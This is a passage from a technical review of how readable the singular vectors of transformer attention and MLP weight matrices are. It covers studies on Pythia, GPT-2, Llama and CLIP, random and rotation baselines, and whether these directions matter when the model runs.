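Ferrando and Voita averaged this score over web pages, program code, arithmetic problems and sentences in four languages. Some heads that hardly mattered for web pages were important for code, arithmetic or non-English text, with different heads for each. They found heads for non-English text in general, but none for particular languages.

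They then projected singular vectors from two of the code heads and two of the non-English heads. One code head had a list of words for "return" and another that started with "function". The other had separate vectors for Java, Apple software, Android, and names such as "userId" and "filename". In one non-English head, one vector's list contained Chinese, Japanese and Cyrillic characters, and another's contained fragments of French and Italian.

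Comparing a head's lists with the text that activated it is a better test than browsing, because the text gives some idea of what the lists should contain. But Ferrando and Voita say only that some of the specialised heads write readable concepts. They show ten of the roughly 131,000 vectors in the model's heads, so the success rate is unknown.

The fit is also sometimes loose. One vector in the second non-English head is about Australia, with "Queensland", "Sydney" and "Australian" near the top. These words refer to a place outside Europe and North America, but they are English.

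The Serbian word for "chronology" appears both in this list and in the list of file and user names. It may have an unusually long token vector, which would raise its raw score in many unrelated lists. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that dividing token vectors by their lengths reduces the influence of less interpretable tokens. That study also covers small BLOOM and Qwen2 models, but it compares the whole spaces that heads read from and write to, so it doesn't test whether individual singular vectors have themes.

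### Pythia: heads that promote facts and heads that copy

A prompt can contradict what a model learned in training. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, gave GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B prompts that stated a falsehood, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then asked for the same fact, so that the model could either copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". They projected each head's output through the unembedding to see which answer it favoured, and split the results by the type of answer.

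They show singular-vector lists for six of the heads that stood out, all in Pythia-6.9B. The study therefore adds no new lists for GPT-2.

| Head | Answer it favours | What its lists contain |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 18 | the fact, except for organisations | places and languages |
| Layer 21, head 7 | the fact, for organisations | food, clothing and hobbies |
| Layer 24, head 5 | the copy for locations, the fact for languages | places, nearly all in English-speaking Commonwealth countries |
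| Layer 19, head 31 | the copy, except for organisations | some US geography, some materials |
| Layer 16, head 17 | the copy, for organisations | hard to read, with no geography |
| Layer 15, head 17 | the copy, for all types | mostly grammatical tokens |

The lists match the heads' behaviour well in layers 20 and 24. In layer 21, the lists are easy to read but have no obvious connection with organisations. The materials in layer 19 include "aluminum", "algae" and "almond", which all start with "al", so the theme could be spelling rather than materials.

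Campregher and colleagues found the lists of the two fact-promoting heads much clearer than those of the copying heads. They report that in 2023 Yu, Merullo and Pavlick saw a similar contrast in Pythia-1.4B, where some heads had geographical lists but the list of the head that contributed most to copying had no particular subject.

The SVD may explain this. A head that copies whatever it attends to has to treat many directions alike, so its OV matrix would act roughly like multiplication by a constant on the space it reads. Its singular values would then be nearly equal, and the singular vectors the solver returns within that space would be largely arbitrary. Plotting the copying heads' singular values would show whether this is happening.

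Even when a list correctly shows a head's subject, it may suggest the wrong function. Someone who saw the place names listed for head 18 of layer 20 would probably guess that the head supplies facts about places. Campregher and colleagues tested fact-promoting heads by strengthening their attention to the answer stated in the prompt. When that answer was true and they multiplied the attention by ten, Pythia produced it less than 70% of the time, often producing "the" or "also" instead. These heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general, which promotes the true answer only when the prompt states a false one.

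### Reading a head as a table of token pairs

A singular vector's list can't show an operation such as naming a country's capital. For that, one has to look at the table of token pairs that Dar and colleagues used. In terms of the singular pieces, its entry for input token s and output token t is

M_st = Σᵢ σᵢ (a_s·uᵢ)(vᵢ·e_t)

where a_s is the input token's embedding and e_t is the output token's column in the unembedding. In any single piece, the input only changes the size and sign of the scores, so every input gives the same ranking of outputs or its reverse. A head that maps France to Paris and Egypt to Cairo needs at least two pieces.

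Suppose that the token vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles, and that the head gives these scores:

| Input | Paris | Cairo |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 1 |
| Egypt | 1 | 2 |

The first singular piece adds 1.5 to every cell, so Paris and Cairo tie at the top of its list. The second adds 0.5 on the diagonal and subtracts 0.5 elsewhere, so Paris and Cairo are at opposite ends of its list. A reader would label the first list "capitals" and might dismiss the second as a pair of unrelated cities, even though the second piece makes the head choose the right capital.

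Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, examine the full sum instead. Their method, MAPS, starts from lists of token pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital, word to antonym and English to French. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs for which the correct output is among the k highest-scoring tokens for that input. They used k = 10 for most relations, and k = 25 in Llama because its larger vocabulary has more ways to express the same concept. They count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, a threshold they chose after comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones.

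They applied this to every head in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. In the four models whose results they plot, the heads that passed were mostly in middle and upper layers, and the highest scores for a given relation were similar across model families. The coverage is much broader than in any of the studies of singular vectors, but 15% is a low bar, because a head can count as mapping countries to capitals even if it misses the capital for five countries out of six.

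Elhelo and Geva therefore compared the scores with what heads do when the model runs. They gave Llama-3.1 8B short prompts about each input word and checked whether the head's output promoted the expected token. For a head that attends only to the word itself, this measure correlated with the score from the weights at 0.44 to 0.95, depending on the relation. With normal attention, the correlation stayed at 0.85 for country to capital but fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for a word's last letter, so the weights predict a head's behavior less reliably for some operations.

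In Pythia 12B, they also removed up to 150 of the heads with the highest scores for a relation. Accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to zero, compared with 95% when they removed randomly chosen heads, and accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 90%. Removing the heads for other relations affected the control tasks more. For example, removing the heads for comparatives ("fast" to "faster") reduced accuracy on that task from 91% to 20%, but also reduced accuracy on the control tasks from 92% to 63%. In Llama-3.1, the effects were often smaller. These experiments remove whole heads, so they support the labels for heads but don't test individual directions.

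MAPS can also look for operations that nobody listed in advance. For each of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, Elhelo and Geva found the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix lengthens most, took the five highest-scoring outputs for each token, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern in 62% of the heads. In a human check, 80% of its judgments about whether there was a pattern were correct.

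This is the closest match in another model family to Millidge and Black's counts, and it shows a similar trend with depth. In both models, GPT-4o found patterns in 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but in only 20–60% of heads in the early layers and the last few. But many of the patterns are not topics. In a sample of 107 heads with patterns, 36% did something mechanical, such as turning "water" into "Water", and 26% did something linguistic, such as completing "inhib" as "inhibition". A head that capitalises words on every subject may have no theme in its singular vectors but still have a simple description as a table.

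Two careful readers could describe the same head quite differently if they chose different token pairs. In GPT-2 XL, the pairs that Elhelo and Geva selected had almost no overlap with the highest-scoring pairs in the whole table, which were the pairs Dar and colleagues had read. The highest-scoring pairs tend to contain tokens with long vectors and may all come from a few input tokens.

### Image models before CLIP

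*The SVD of Convolutional Weights* applied the SVD to image classifiers in August 2022, three months before Millidge and Black's post on GPT-2. The classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. If a layer has 64 filters, each covering a 3 × 3 patch in 3 colour channels, its weights fit in a 64 × 27 matrix with one filter per row. Each singular vector on the input side is then a pattern over one small patch.

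The case for starting with the largest singular values is similar to the one for GPT-2, but depends partly on the nonlinearity. The paper cites earlier work showing that only activations aligned with the strongest singular vectors persist after a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. It also cites evidence that a network's individual channels are more meaningful than random rotations of them, which is a reason not to abandon the channels too quickly.

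A classifier like this has no vocabulary to project onto, so the researchers used images optimised to produce a strong response along a singular vector, and illustrated the approach with examples. The study is a precursor because it uses the SVD, but it can't confirm that singular vectors give readable word lists.

### CLIP: matching vectors to phrases

CLIP maps images and captions into the same space, which makes up for the lack of a vocabulary. *From Weights to Concepts* projects each singular vector of an OV matrix into that space and compares it with about 1.35 million words and phrases from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. The main tests cover the last four of the 24 layers of OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, an open version of CLIP. Each layer has 16 heads with 64 write directions per head, which gives 4,096 directions across the four layers.

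The study describes each vector v as a weighted sum of a few phrases. It first picks the phrase most similar to v, fits its weight, and subtracts the result to get a remainder r. It then picks each further phrase c by the score

r·c + λ × (average similarity between c and the phrases already chosen)

and refits all the weights, which can't be negative. The first term favours phrases that account for what is left of v, and the second favours phrases that belong together. The examples use five phrases and λ = 0.3. One vector came out as "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background".

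GPT-5-mini rated how coherent each set of phrases was, and the study measured how closely their weighted sum matched the original vector. Taking the nearest phrases gave coherent sets that matched the vector poorly, and adding more phrases barely improved the match. With λ = 0, the match was much better but the phrases were less coherent. The full method fell between these two on both measures.

This result is relevant to GPT-2 because token projection also takes the nearest words. It suggests that a coherent list may cover only a narrow part of a vector. Millidge and Black's finding is consistent with this: when they turned token lists back into directions, the cosine similarity was only about 0.5. However, the coherence ratings for CLIP aren't independent evidence of meaning, because the second term selects for coherence.

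Coherence and match both improved towards the last layer, so the trend with depth also holds in a very different model. The study suggests that earlier layers process simpler visual features that ConceptNet describes poorly, and that CLIP's output projection fits those layers less well. These are versions of the content and dictionary explanations for GPT-2. In the last layer, read directions matched their phrases slightly less well than write directions.

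#### The top five pairs in each head

For 14 chosen heads in four CLIP models, the study shows the five strongest pairs of read and write directions, each with its phrases and the most similar images from a large collection. Two heads from ViT-L/14 show the pattern:

| Pair | Colour head reads | Colour head writes | Location head reads | Location head writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellowish | red | rooms in a house | outdoor locations |
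| 2 | orange | purple | street | event rooms |
| 3 | yellow | blue | backyard | shops |
| 4 | light green | orange | areas of a home | roads and cars |
| 5 | brown | yellow and blue | celebrations | travel areas |

Here a whole head deals with one subject, as several of the GPT-2 heads did. Other heads in the same model deal with people, materials or letters of the alphabet. The letter head's phrases matched letters in the images' watermarks. The materials head is less consistent, since one of its read directions is about food and one of its write directions mixes steel with drink.

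The two sides of a pair are about the same subject but rarely mean the same thing, and some look like opposites. The third pair can also act with the opposite sign, so we can't conclude that the colour head turns yellow into blue. Because the phrases can't have negative weights, they describe only one end of each vector.

The study also found colour heads in ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14, and location heads in ViT-H/14 and MobileCLIP. This recurrence across sizes and training methods is encouraging, but these are selected examples. The study does not report how many heads in each model have a single subject.

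#### Agreement with labels from activations

TextSpan, an earlier method by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, labels CLIP's heads by running the model on many images and finding text that accounts for each head's output. *From Weights to Concepts* reports that many of these labels match the subjects of the top singular vectors. The singular vectors also separate red from blue within a head that TextSpan labels simply as dealing with colours.

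The agreement between weights and activations is useful evidence because the two methods could easily have produced different results. But the study reports no match rate, and both methods use CLIP's text encoder to find labels, so they could share its errors.

A more informative test uses the labels to edit the model. Waterbirds is a set of pictures in which many birds appear against the wrong background, such as land birds over water, and CLIP often relies on the background. The study had GPT-5-mini pick out singular vectors with descriptions related to backgrounds or locations, and set their singular values to zero:

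| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random vectors removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Heads chosen with TextSpan removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Chosen singular vectors removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The descriptions are informative, since removing random vectors made the model slightly worse. But most of the gain seems to come from finding the right heads, because choosing individual vectors within them added only 0.9 points overall and 2.6 points for the worst group.

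### What changes in newer language models

Newer language models differ from GPT-2 in ways that affect what a list means, and sometimes whether the SVD is well defined. The results for Llama 3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B mentioned earlier come from example texts, layer outputs and steering, so they don't settle whether those models' lists are as readable as GPT-2's.

#### Gated MLPs

Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use gated MLPs, which have two input matrices instead of one:

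MLP(x) = (f(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up) W_down

In models whose MLPs have two input matrices, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one from each matrix. Each matrix has read directions with token lists, and you need both sets of lists to tell what makes a neuron active. The factor from W_up can be negative, so a neuron can add its output vector with either sign, and both the top and the bottom of even a single neuron's token list are worth reading.

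The singular vectors of W_up and W_down also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Tripling a neuron's row in W_down and dividing its column in W_up by three doesn't change the model's output. Suppose two neurons write along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. If both rows have length 1, the first write direction lies halfway between them, and its list would blend the two neurons' themes. If the second row is three times as long, the first write direction lies within about 3 degrees of that row, and its list would mostly reflect the second neuron's theme.

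Weight decay favours similar lengths for each column of W_up and the corresponding row of W_down, so trained models probably don't have very uneven scales. Rescaling every column of W_up to length 1, and the rows of W_down to compensate, would remove the ambiguity. GPT-2's MLP doesn't have this problem because its nonlinear function doesn't simply scale with its input.

#### Shared value matrices

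In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same key and value matrices, but each has its own query and output matrices. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer in groups of four. The read directions of all four heads in a group lie in the same 128-dimensional space, while their write directions can differ.

One can still decompose each head separately, but the results for heads in a group aren't independent. Elhelo and Geva found that grouped heads in Llama-3.1 often implement the same relation, or suppress its output. Four readable heads from one group are therefore weaker evidence than four from different groups.

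#### Vocabularies and embeddings

Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 in GPT-2's, and covers many more languages. Spelling variants and translations of a single concept can therefore fill a list. This already happens in Llama 2, which has a smaller multilingual vocabulary. One of Ferrando and Voita's lists for that model consists of "return" in various forms and a Chinese character with the same meaning. All ten tokens share a theme, so the list would easily pass a threshold like Millidge and Black's, but it is much less informative than ten different words on one subject. For a fair comparison with GPT-2, researchers should merge such variants before counting and then read further down the list.

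Many newer models also have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so it is unclear which one to use for interpreting read directions. Names that span several tokens could also cause problems, but MAPS worked fairly well on them. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting, its scores predicted the heads' outputs about as well for these names as for single tokens, or better.

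#### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs in each layer, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Millidge and Black thought that GPT-2's MLP matrices cover many subjects because the model has so few of them. Experts offer a good way to test this because each has its own matrices to decompose. If they are right, the singular vectors of a single expert should share a subject more often than those of an ordinary MLP. They might not if the router sorts tokens by something other than subject, such as grammar or punctuation, so the test would also need a record of which tokens each expert receives.

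## Would other directions look just as meaningful?

Millidge and Black's one control was to apply their method to random matrices, with entries drawn independently from a normal distribution. They saw no themes in the resulting token lists. So the readable lists in GPT-2 depend on something that training put into the weights.

The control matrix's singular vectors point in uniformly random directions, so the control only compares the strongest directions of a trained matrix with arbitrary directions in a 1,024-dimensional space. It can't show whether the trained matrix's singular vectors look more meaningful than its neurons, or than other directions in the span of its top singular vectors. Millidge and Black judged the random lists by eye, knowing where they came from, and gave no count.

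### Why random directions rarely give themes

Arbitrary directions are an easy baseline to beat, as a short calculation shows. Subtracting the average token vector from every token vector doesn't change the order of any list. Suppose the resulting vectors all have the same length. The tokens' scores on a random direction then roughly follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between two tokens' scores across random directions equals the cosine between their vectors. To reach the top ten of 50,257 tokens, a token has to score about 3.5 standard deviations above the average.

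If "ice" scores 4 on a random direction, a token whose vector has a cosine of 0.7 with that of "ice", perhaps a capitalised form, has about a 15% chance of joining it in the top ten. For a less related token, with a cosine of 0.3, the chance is under 1%. A random list should therefore contain an occasional pair of related tokens but hardly ever a large group that shares a theme. This fits the baseline of Geva and colleagues, whose annotators found patterns covering 16% of the tokens in lists from random vectors.

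A direction needs only modest alignment with a group of related token vectors to look much more meaningful. Training could produce this alignment in many directions at once, including ones the model doesn't use as units.

### Themes in the unembedding itself

Token projection sends every direction through the unembedding, which has themes of its own. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied the SVD to the unembedding matrices of three models and ignored all their other weights. In the notation used so far, the decomposition is

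W_Uᵀ = Σᵢ sᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ

where bᵢ is a direction in the residual stream and aᵢ contains one number per token. Multiplying the row vector bᵢᵀ by W_U gives sᵢaᵢᵀ, so the top tokens of aᵢ are exactly the token projection of bᵢ. These are the same kind of list as Millidge and Black's, but no attention head or MLP contributed to them.

Many of the lists have clear themes:

| Model | Examples from the first 30 singular vectors |
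|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | punctuation and very common words (1st), formal specification terms such as "VALID" and "REQUIRED" (8th), software terms (9th), numbers (26th) |
| Gemma-2-2B (Google) | English words printed with the old long s (1st and 5th), French plural adjectives (3rd), adverbs such as "ironically" and "inevitably" (15th) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (Alibaba) | Korean characters (several vectors), with most of the rest mixing unrelated languages and subjects |

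The first vector of GPT-OSS-120B looks much like the typical first singular vector in GPT-2, which also gives a list of very common tokens. A matrix that writes along such a direction may be important to the model, but the direction's token list could just as well come from the unembedding.

Miyashita also scored each list by the average cosine between the vectors of its top 20 tokens. Over the first 30 singular vectors, the mean was 0.14 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.25 for Qwen and 0.39 for Gemma. These scores are poor evidence of meaning, because tokens that all score high on one direction must share a component along it. If each token had a cosine of 0.5 with the direction and the tokens were otherwise unrelated, the score would be 0.25. One list of Korean characters scored 0.64, although Miyashita found that its tokens shared a script but had no common meaning.

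The unembedding also favours some directions over others. For any direction v,

vW_U = Σᵢ sᵢ(v·bᵢ)aᵢᵀ

so each component of v counts in proportion to sᵢ. In Gemma, s₁ is about 410 and s₂ about 107. A direction with a cosine of only 0.2 to b₁ therefore gets as large a contribution from it as it would get from b₂ with a cosine of 0.76. A list can show what the unembedding amplifies more than what makes up most of the direction.

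The structure in token vectors corresponds to human judgements of meaning. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) built directions for 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, in Google's Gemma-3 models by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with people's ratings of the same words at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The scales also overlapped heavily, with three dimensions accounting for 40–55% of the variance across all 28.

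The result from Kozlowski and colleagues means that a theme, or a pair of opposites at the two ends of a list, needn't come from the head or MLP under study. It doesn't mean that an arbitrary direction would have a theme, because they already knew the words when they chose these directions.

One possible check is to whiten the token vectors, which rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, and see whether a list keeps its theme. But when Kozlowski and colleagues tried whitening, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%, which suggests that the unequal variance carries some of the meaning. A list that lost its theme after whitening would be suspect, but that alone wouldn't be enough to dismiss it.

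### Themes from word counts

The commenter who raised latent semantic analysis was making a similar point. A tiny table of word counts is enough to see why that method yields themes:

| Word | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| flame | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| law | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| court | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The SVD gives three pieces with singular values of 3, 2 and 1. On the word side, the first piece has equal weights on "fire" and "flame" and zero on the rest, and the second has equal weights on "law" and "court". The third gives "fire" and "flame" weights with opposite signs because one is more common in the first document and the other in the second, even though the words aren't opposites in meaning.

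The commenter drew two possible lessons without choosing between them. Readable singular vectors may not justify inferring "semantic processing", since word counts yield them too. Or much of what people call semantic processing may be simple statistical association, which the later layers have learned.

The two cases may be closer than an analogy. Consider the last MLP, and leave out the final layer norm. If p_w is the probability that the model gives to token w, and y_w is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others, one step of plain gradient descent on W_out adds

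η mᵀ(y − p)W_Uᵀ

where η is the step size and m is the row of neuron activations. Treat W_U as fixed and add up all the steps, and the trained matrix is

W_out = (initial values) + η C W_Uᵀ

where C is a table with one row per neuron and one column per token. Each entry adds up how active the neuron was when that token came next, minus what the model's predictions implied. This is a table of co-occurrence with neurons in place of documents.

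On this account, training adds a weighted sum of token vectors to each row of W_out. Apart from the leftover initial values, every singular vector is then also a weighted sum of token vectors, and so is every mixture of singular vectors. All of these directions should lean towards groups of tokens that occur in similar contexts, so they should all look more meaningful than directions from a random matrix.

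The argument is only a sketch. Real training uses a more complicated optimiser and also changes W_U. The derivation covers only the last block. It also suggests that the clearest W_out lists should be at the end of the network, but in GPT-2 medium they were in the middle.

A stronger baseline would be latent semantic analysis of web text, which relies on word counts. The same judges could score its word lists mixed with lists from GPT-2. If the baseline also gave a theme in 70–80% of cases, GPT-2's similar score would be evidence that it has learned which words go together, but would hardly support any claim about how it computes with them.

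### Stricter comparisons

Three stricter tests would narrow down where the readability comes from. Each holds more constant than the random-matrix control does:

| Test | What it isolates | A related published test |
|---|---|---|
| Random or shuffled matrices | whether training matters | Millidge and Black by eye; Belrose and colleagues with an automatic score |
| Single neurons' output weights | whether the SVD improves on the matrix's own units | Geva and colleagues compared neurons with random vectors, not with singular vectors |
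| Rotations within the span of the top singular vectors | whether the individual vectors matter, or only the space they span | Franco and colleagues rotated singular vectors, but measured attention scores, not token lists |
| Judges who don't know the source of each list | whether expectations raise the count | Belrose and colleagues' automatic score has no expectations, but it is a crude measure of meaning |

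The W_out lists of Belrose and colleagues, which barely beat shuffled ones, are a warning against relying on the first test alone.

#### Neurons

Millidge and Black's claim that singular vectors are better units than neurons is based on browsing both. A fair test would use the same W_out matrix and show the same number of tokens for each vector or neuron. It would also need a rule for choosing neurons, because W_out has 4,096 neurons but only 1,024 singular vectors. It would be reasonable to compare the 50 strongest singular vectors with the 50 neurons that have the longest output vectors.

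The test should also count only one end of each list. A singular vector has two ends, so it has two chances to show a theme, while a GPT-2 neuron mostly uses one. If each end of a singular vector were readable half the time, independently of the other, 75% of vectors would have at least one readable end, compared with 50% of neurons whose single lists were readable at the same rate.

An attention head has no neurons to compare with, and the 64 rows of its W_O depend on an arbitrary choice of basis, so rotations are the natural comparison.

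#### Rotations

The rotation test replaces the top k write directions with k random, mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the same span. It leaves everything else unchanged, including the trained matrix and the unembedding.

Suppose each of the top 30 vectors has its own theme, whose words score 6 standard deviations above the average. A random direction in their span has a component of about 1/√30, or 0.18, along each vector. Each theme then adds only about 1.1 standard deviations to its words' scores, well short of the 3.5 needed to reach the top ten, so most top-ten lists for random directions should have no clear theme. If the lists still had clear themes, there would be no special reason to treat the original singular vectors as the model's units.

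For heads with a single subject, a finer test is whether the singular vectors divide that subject better than rotated directions do, for example by separating countries from cities. A typical token vector in GPT-2 medium, scaled to length 1, would have a projection of length about 0.25 onto a random 64-dimensional space. If place names had projections of length 0.8 onto the space that a head writes to, they would dominate the lists of most directions in that space, and a judge would find "places" in the rotated lists too.

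*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* shows how to interpret a head without choosing directions. It subtracts the average from each token vector, scales the result to length 1, and projects it onto the whole space that the head writes to. The token's score is the length of this projection, which doesn't change when the basis is rotated. This method gives readable token lists for many middle and late heads in GPT-2 small, so the broad subject of a head doesn't depend on the SVD.

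#### Blind judges

A blind test would mix lists from singular vectors, neurons, rotations and random directions and hide the labels, so that judges wouldn't know where each list came from. An automatic judge such as GPT-3 should score the same mixture, because its scores also need a baseline.

Such a study would need about 58 lists per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 50% readable. Four groups would require 232 lists, which would take about an hour and a half to label at the original speed.

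Another commenter recommended methods for evaluating topic models, which sort words into themes. A common method shows a judge five words from a list and one from elsewhere, and asks which doesn't belong. A judge who guesses at random has a one in six chance of being right. This method avoids the arguments about thresholds because the judge never has to decide what counts as a theme.

### Automatic descriptions and their baseline

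The descriptions that Cho and colleagues generated from example texts don't depend on the unembedding. They cover both the query-key and the OV matrices of Llama 3.2-1B and treat the two signs of each vector separately, which gives 12,288 directions. Cho and colleagues tested a description by asking a language model to use it to pick out, from 28 texts, the eight that activated the direction.

The score, called F1, combines the share of activating texts that the judge found with the share of its picks that were right:

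F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct picks, FP the number of wrong picks and FN the number of misses. Some descriptions scored very high. One query direction, described as references to specific years or numbers, scored 0.96, and a key direction for the word "he" scored 1.00.

Cho and colleagues don't derive their chance level of 0.143, and it seems low for this set-up. A judge who picked all 28 texts would get 16/36, or 0.44, and one who tossed a coin for each would average about 0.36. Scores above 0.9 are far above all these figures, but a score of 0.3 would be no better than guessing.

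In the many cases that scored zero, the judge found none of the eight activating texts. Guessing rarely does that badly, so the more likely cause is a description so inaccurate that the judge rejected every text or picked only wrong ones. These directions may be too abstract to describe, as Cho and colleagues suspect, or they may have no single meaning.

They also reject the high scores as evidence that singular vectors are meaningful, calling that inference "invalid". They argue instead from the special place of singular vectors in the weights and from experiments that remove them. The first reason is weak on its own, because a direction can be very important in a matrix without matching anything a person could name.

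#### Trained and random transformers

One of the studies behind their caution is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In it, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on residual-stream activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for several versions of each model that had learned little or nothing:

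- In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance.
- Another did this too but kept the trained embedding and unembedding.
- A third was the model as it stood before training.

An added control gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 of the directions, called latents. It then had to use each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated that latent.

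The random transformers often scored close to the trained ones, especially among the larger models. Only the control fell to about chance. So a model can get a good average score without any learned computation. Consistent token vectors, even random ones, seem to be enough, because a latent can then respond to one particular token, which makes it easy to describe accurately.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. They conclude only that these scores can't establish that sparse autoencoders find learned features, not that the autoencoders fail to find them. They tested one family of models and used one language model to write the descriptions.

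The result applies directly to descriptions like those of Cho and colleagues, which also start from activating text. It applies less to token lists. Millidge and Black's control was roughly random weights with a trained unembedding, and its token lists had no themes. Token projection therefore seems to pass a test that the autoencoder scores failed, although Millidge and Black judged the lists by eye.

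The difference makes sense because an autoencoder trains on activations from real text, so it can find the text's structure even in a random model, while the SVD of a random matrix uses no text. But a trained matrix reflects the statistics of its training text, so its singular vectors could look more meaningful than a random matrix's without capturing anything beyond those statistics.

### When should singular vectors match features?

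A theoretical reason to expect singular vectors to match a model's features would make up for some of the missing controls. Franco and colleagues provide one, but only for query-key matrices.

Their main theorem covers a head that should attend exactly when feature x₁ is present in the query token and feature y₁ in the key token. After training, the query-key matrix has a single piece, with

u₁ ∝ G⁻¹x₁, where G = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

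The sum runs over all features that can appear in the query token, and v₁ has the same form on the key side. If the features are spread equally in all directions, G is a multiple of the identity and u₁ points exactly along x₁. Otherwise, u₁ tilts away from features that could be mistaken for x₁.

For example, if two features in two dimensions are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives u₁ = (0.8, −0.6). This singular vector is a good detector for x₁ because it is at right angles to x₂, so the head can detect x₁ without reacting to x₂. However, it is 37 degrees from x₁, so it represents the feature's own direction less accurately.

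Real features don't spread equally. Franco and colleagues estimated how unevenly they spread in GPT-2, using directions from sparse autoencoders as stand-ins for the features, and built the same degree of unevenness into their toy model. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, even when the toy model was close to the most uneven case in GPT-2.

Several pairs of features can match several singular vectors only if the features are nearly perpendicular. In the toy model, the features became nearly perpendicular on their own. The head learned the most important pair first, and the other features then shifted to overlap less with it, because the model also had to reconstruct its input and overlap made that harder. When a head had to handle more features than it had dimensions, some features shared singular vectors, though most vectors still matched a feature.

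Besides the Pythia-160M test described earlier, Franco and colleagues ran a similar sparsity test on GPT-2, using 128 prompts that ask the model to choose between two names. In most cases, a few singular vectors again accounted for a head's preference. This suggests that the vectors match features, since sparsity appeared in the toy model only when a relevant feature was present. But the heads came from earlier research on this one task, and some of the Pythia heads weren't very sparse. Franco and colleagues also warn that some singular vectors may match directions that many features share, rather than individual features.

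None of this carries over directly to OV or MLP matrices. The proof depends on how attention scores work, and the toy model has no target for what the head writes. One can still ask what a similar result would need. If a head turns features rᵢ into features wᵢ with strengths cᵢ, its OV matrix is

Σᵢ cᵢrᵢwᵢᵀ

This sum is the matrix's SVD if the rᵢ are unit vectors at right angles to one another and so are the wᵢ. The strengths must also all differ, or the singular vectors aren't unique. A head that handles a few distinct concepts might come close to meeting these conditions, but an MLP matrix that packs in more features than it has dimensions can't meet them for all its features.

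The theoretical case for meaningful singular vectors is strongest for query-key matrices, but Millidge and Black could hardly read the token lists from those matrices. The readable lists came from OV and MLP matrices, which no comparable theorem covers. A natural way to test whether OV singular vectors also match features would be to add a target for the head's output to Franco and colleagues' toy model.

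## Do these directions matter when the model runs?

A singular vector can have a large singular value and a clear token list and still have little effect on the model's predictions. What a piece writes depends on how often real text supplies an input along uᵢ as well as on σᵢ. Over many inputs x, the average squared length of what piece i writes is

σᵢ² × average of (x·uᵢ)²

Suppose one piece has σ = 10 but x·u is typically about 0.01, while another has σ = 2 and x·u is typically about 0.5. The first piece writes vectors of length about 0.1 and the second writes vectors of length about 1. Someone who reads the pieces in order of singular value would start with the first, even though its output is typically about a tenth as large.

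Training could prevent this mismatch by making each matrix amplify the directions that its inputs contain, and there is some evidence that it does. Staats and colleagues compared singular vectors with input directions in block 10 of Pythia and Llama. The vectors with the largest singular values matched input directions closely in the query, key and value matrices, but hardly at all in the attention output matrix. However, their measure takes the best match among all input directions, including those along which the inputs barely vary, so a close match doesn't show that the inputs vary much along that singular vector.

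### How much of the output do the top vectors capture?

Manvi and Tajreen, who work at a company called Aquin Labs, measured use more directly. Their figures for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, given earlier, are based on the share of the squared length of a layer's output h that lies along a unit vector v:

(h·v)² / ‖h‖²

They averaged this share over 16,384 tokens and subtracted the share for a random direction. The table also shows results for other layers, in percentage points per vector. The slice vectors again come from separate SVDs of slices of W_out.

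| Layer | Singular vectors of the whole W_out | Slice vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 10.7 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| 18 | 1.6 | 17.2 |
| 25 (last) | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Except in the last layer, a slice vector captured about 7 to 11 times as much of the output as a singular vector of the whole matrix. The gap was smaller for the attention output matrix, which covers all the heads in a layer. For that matrix, each singular vector captured 5.5 to 10.2 points and each slice vector captured 14.6 to 38.3.

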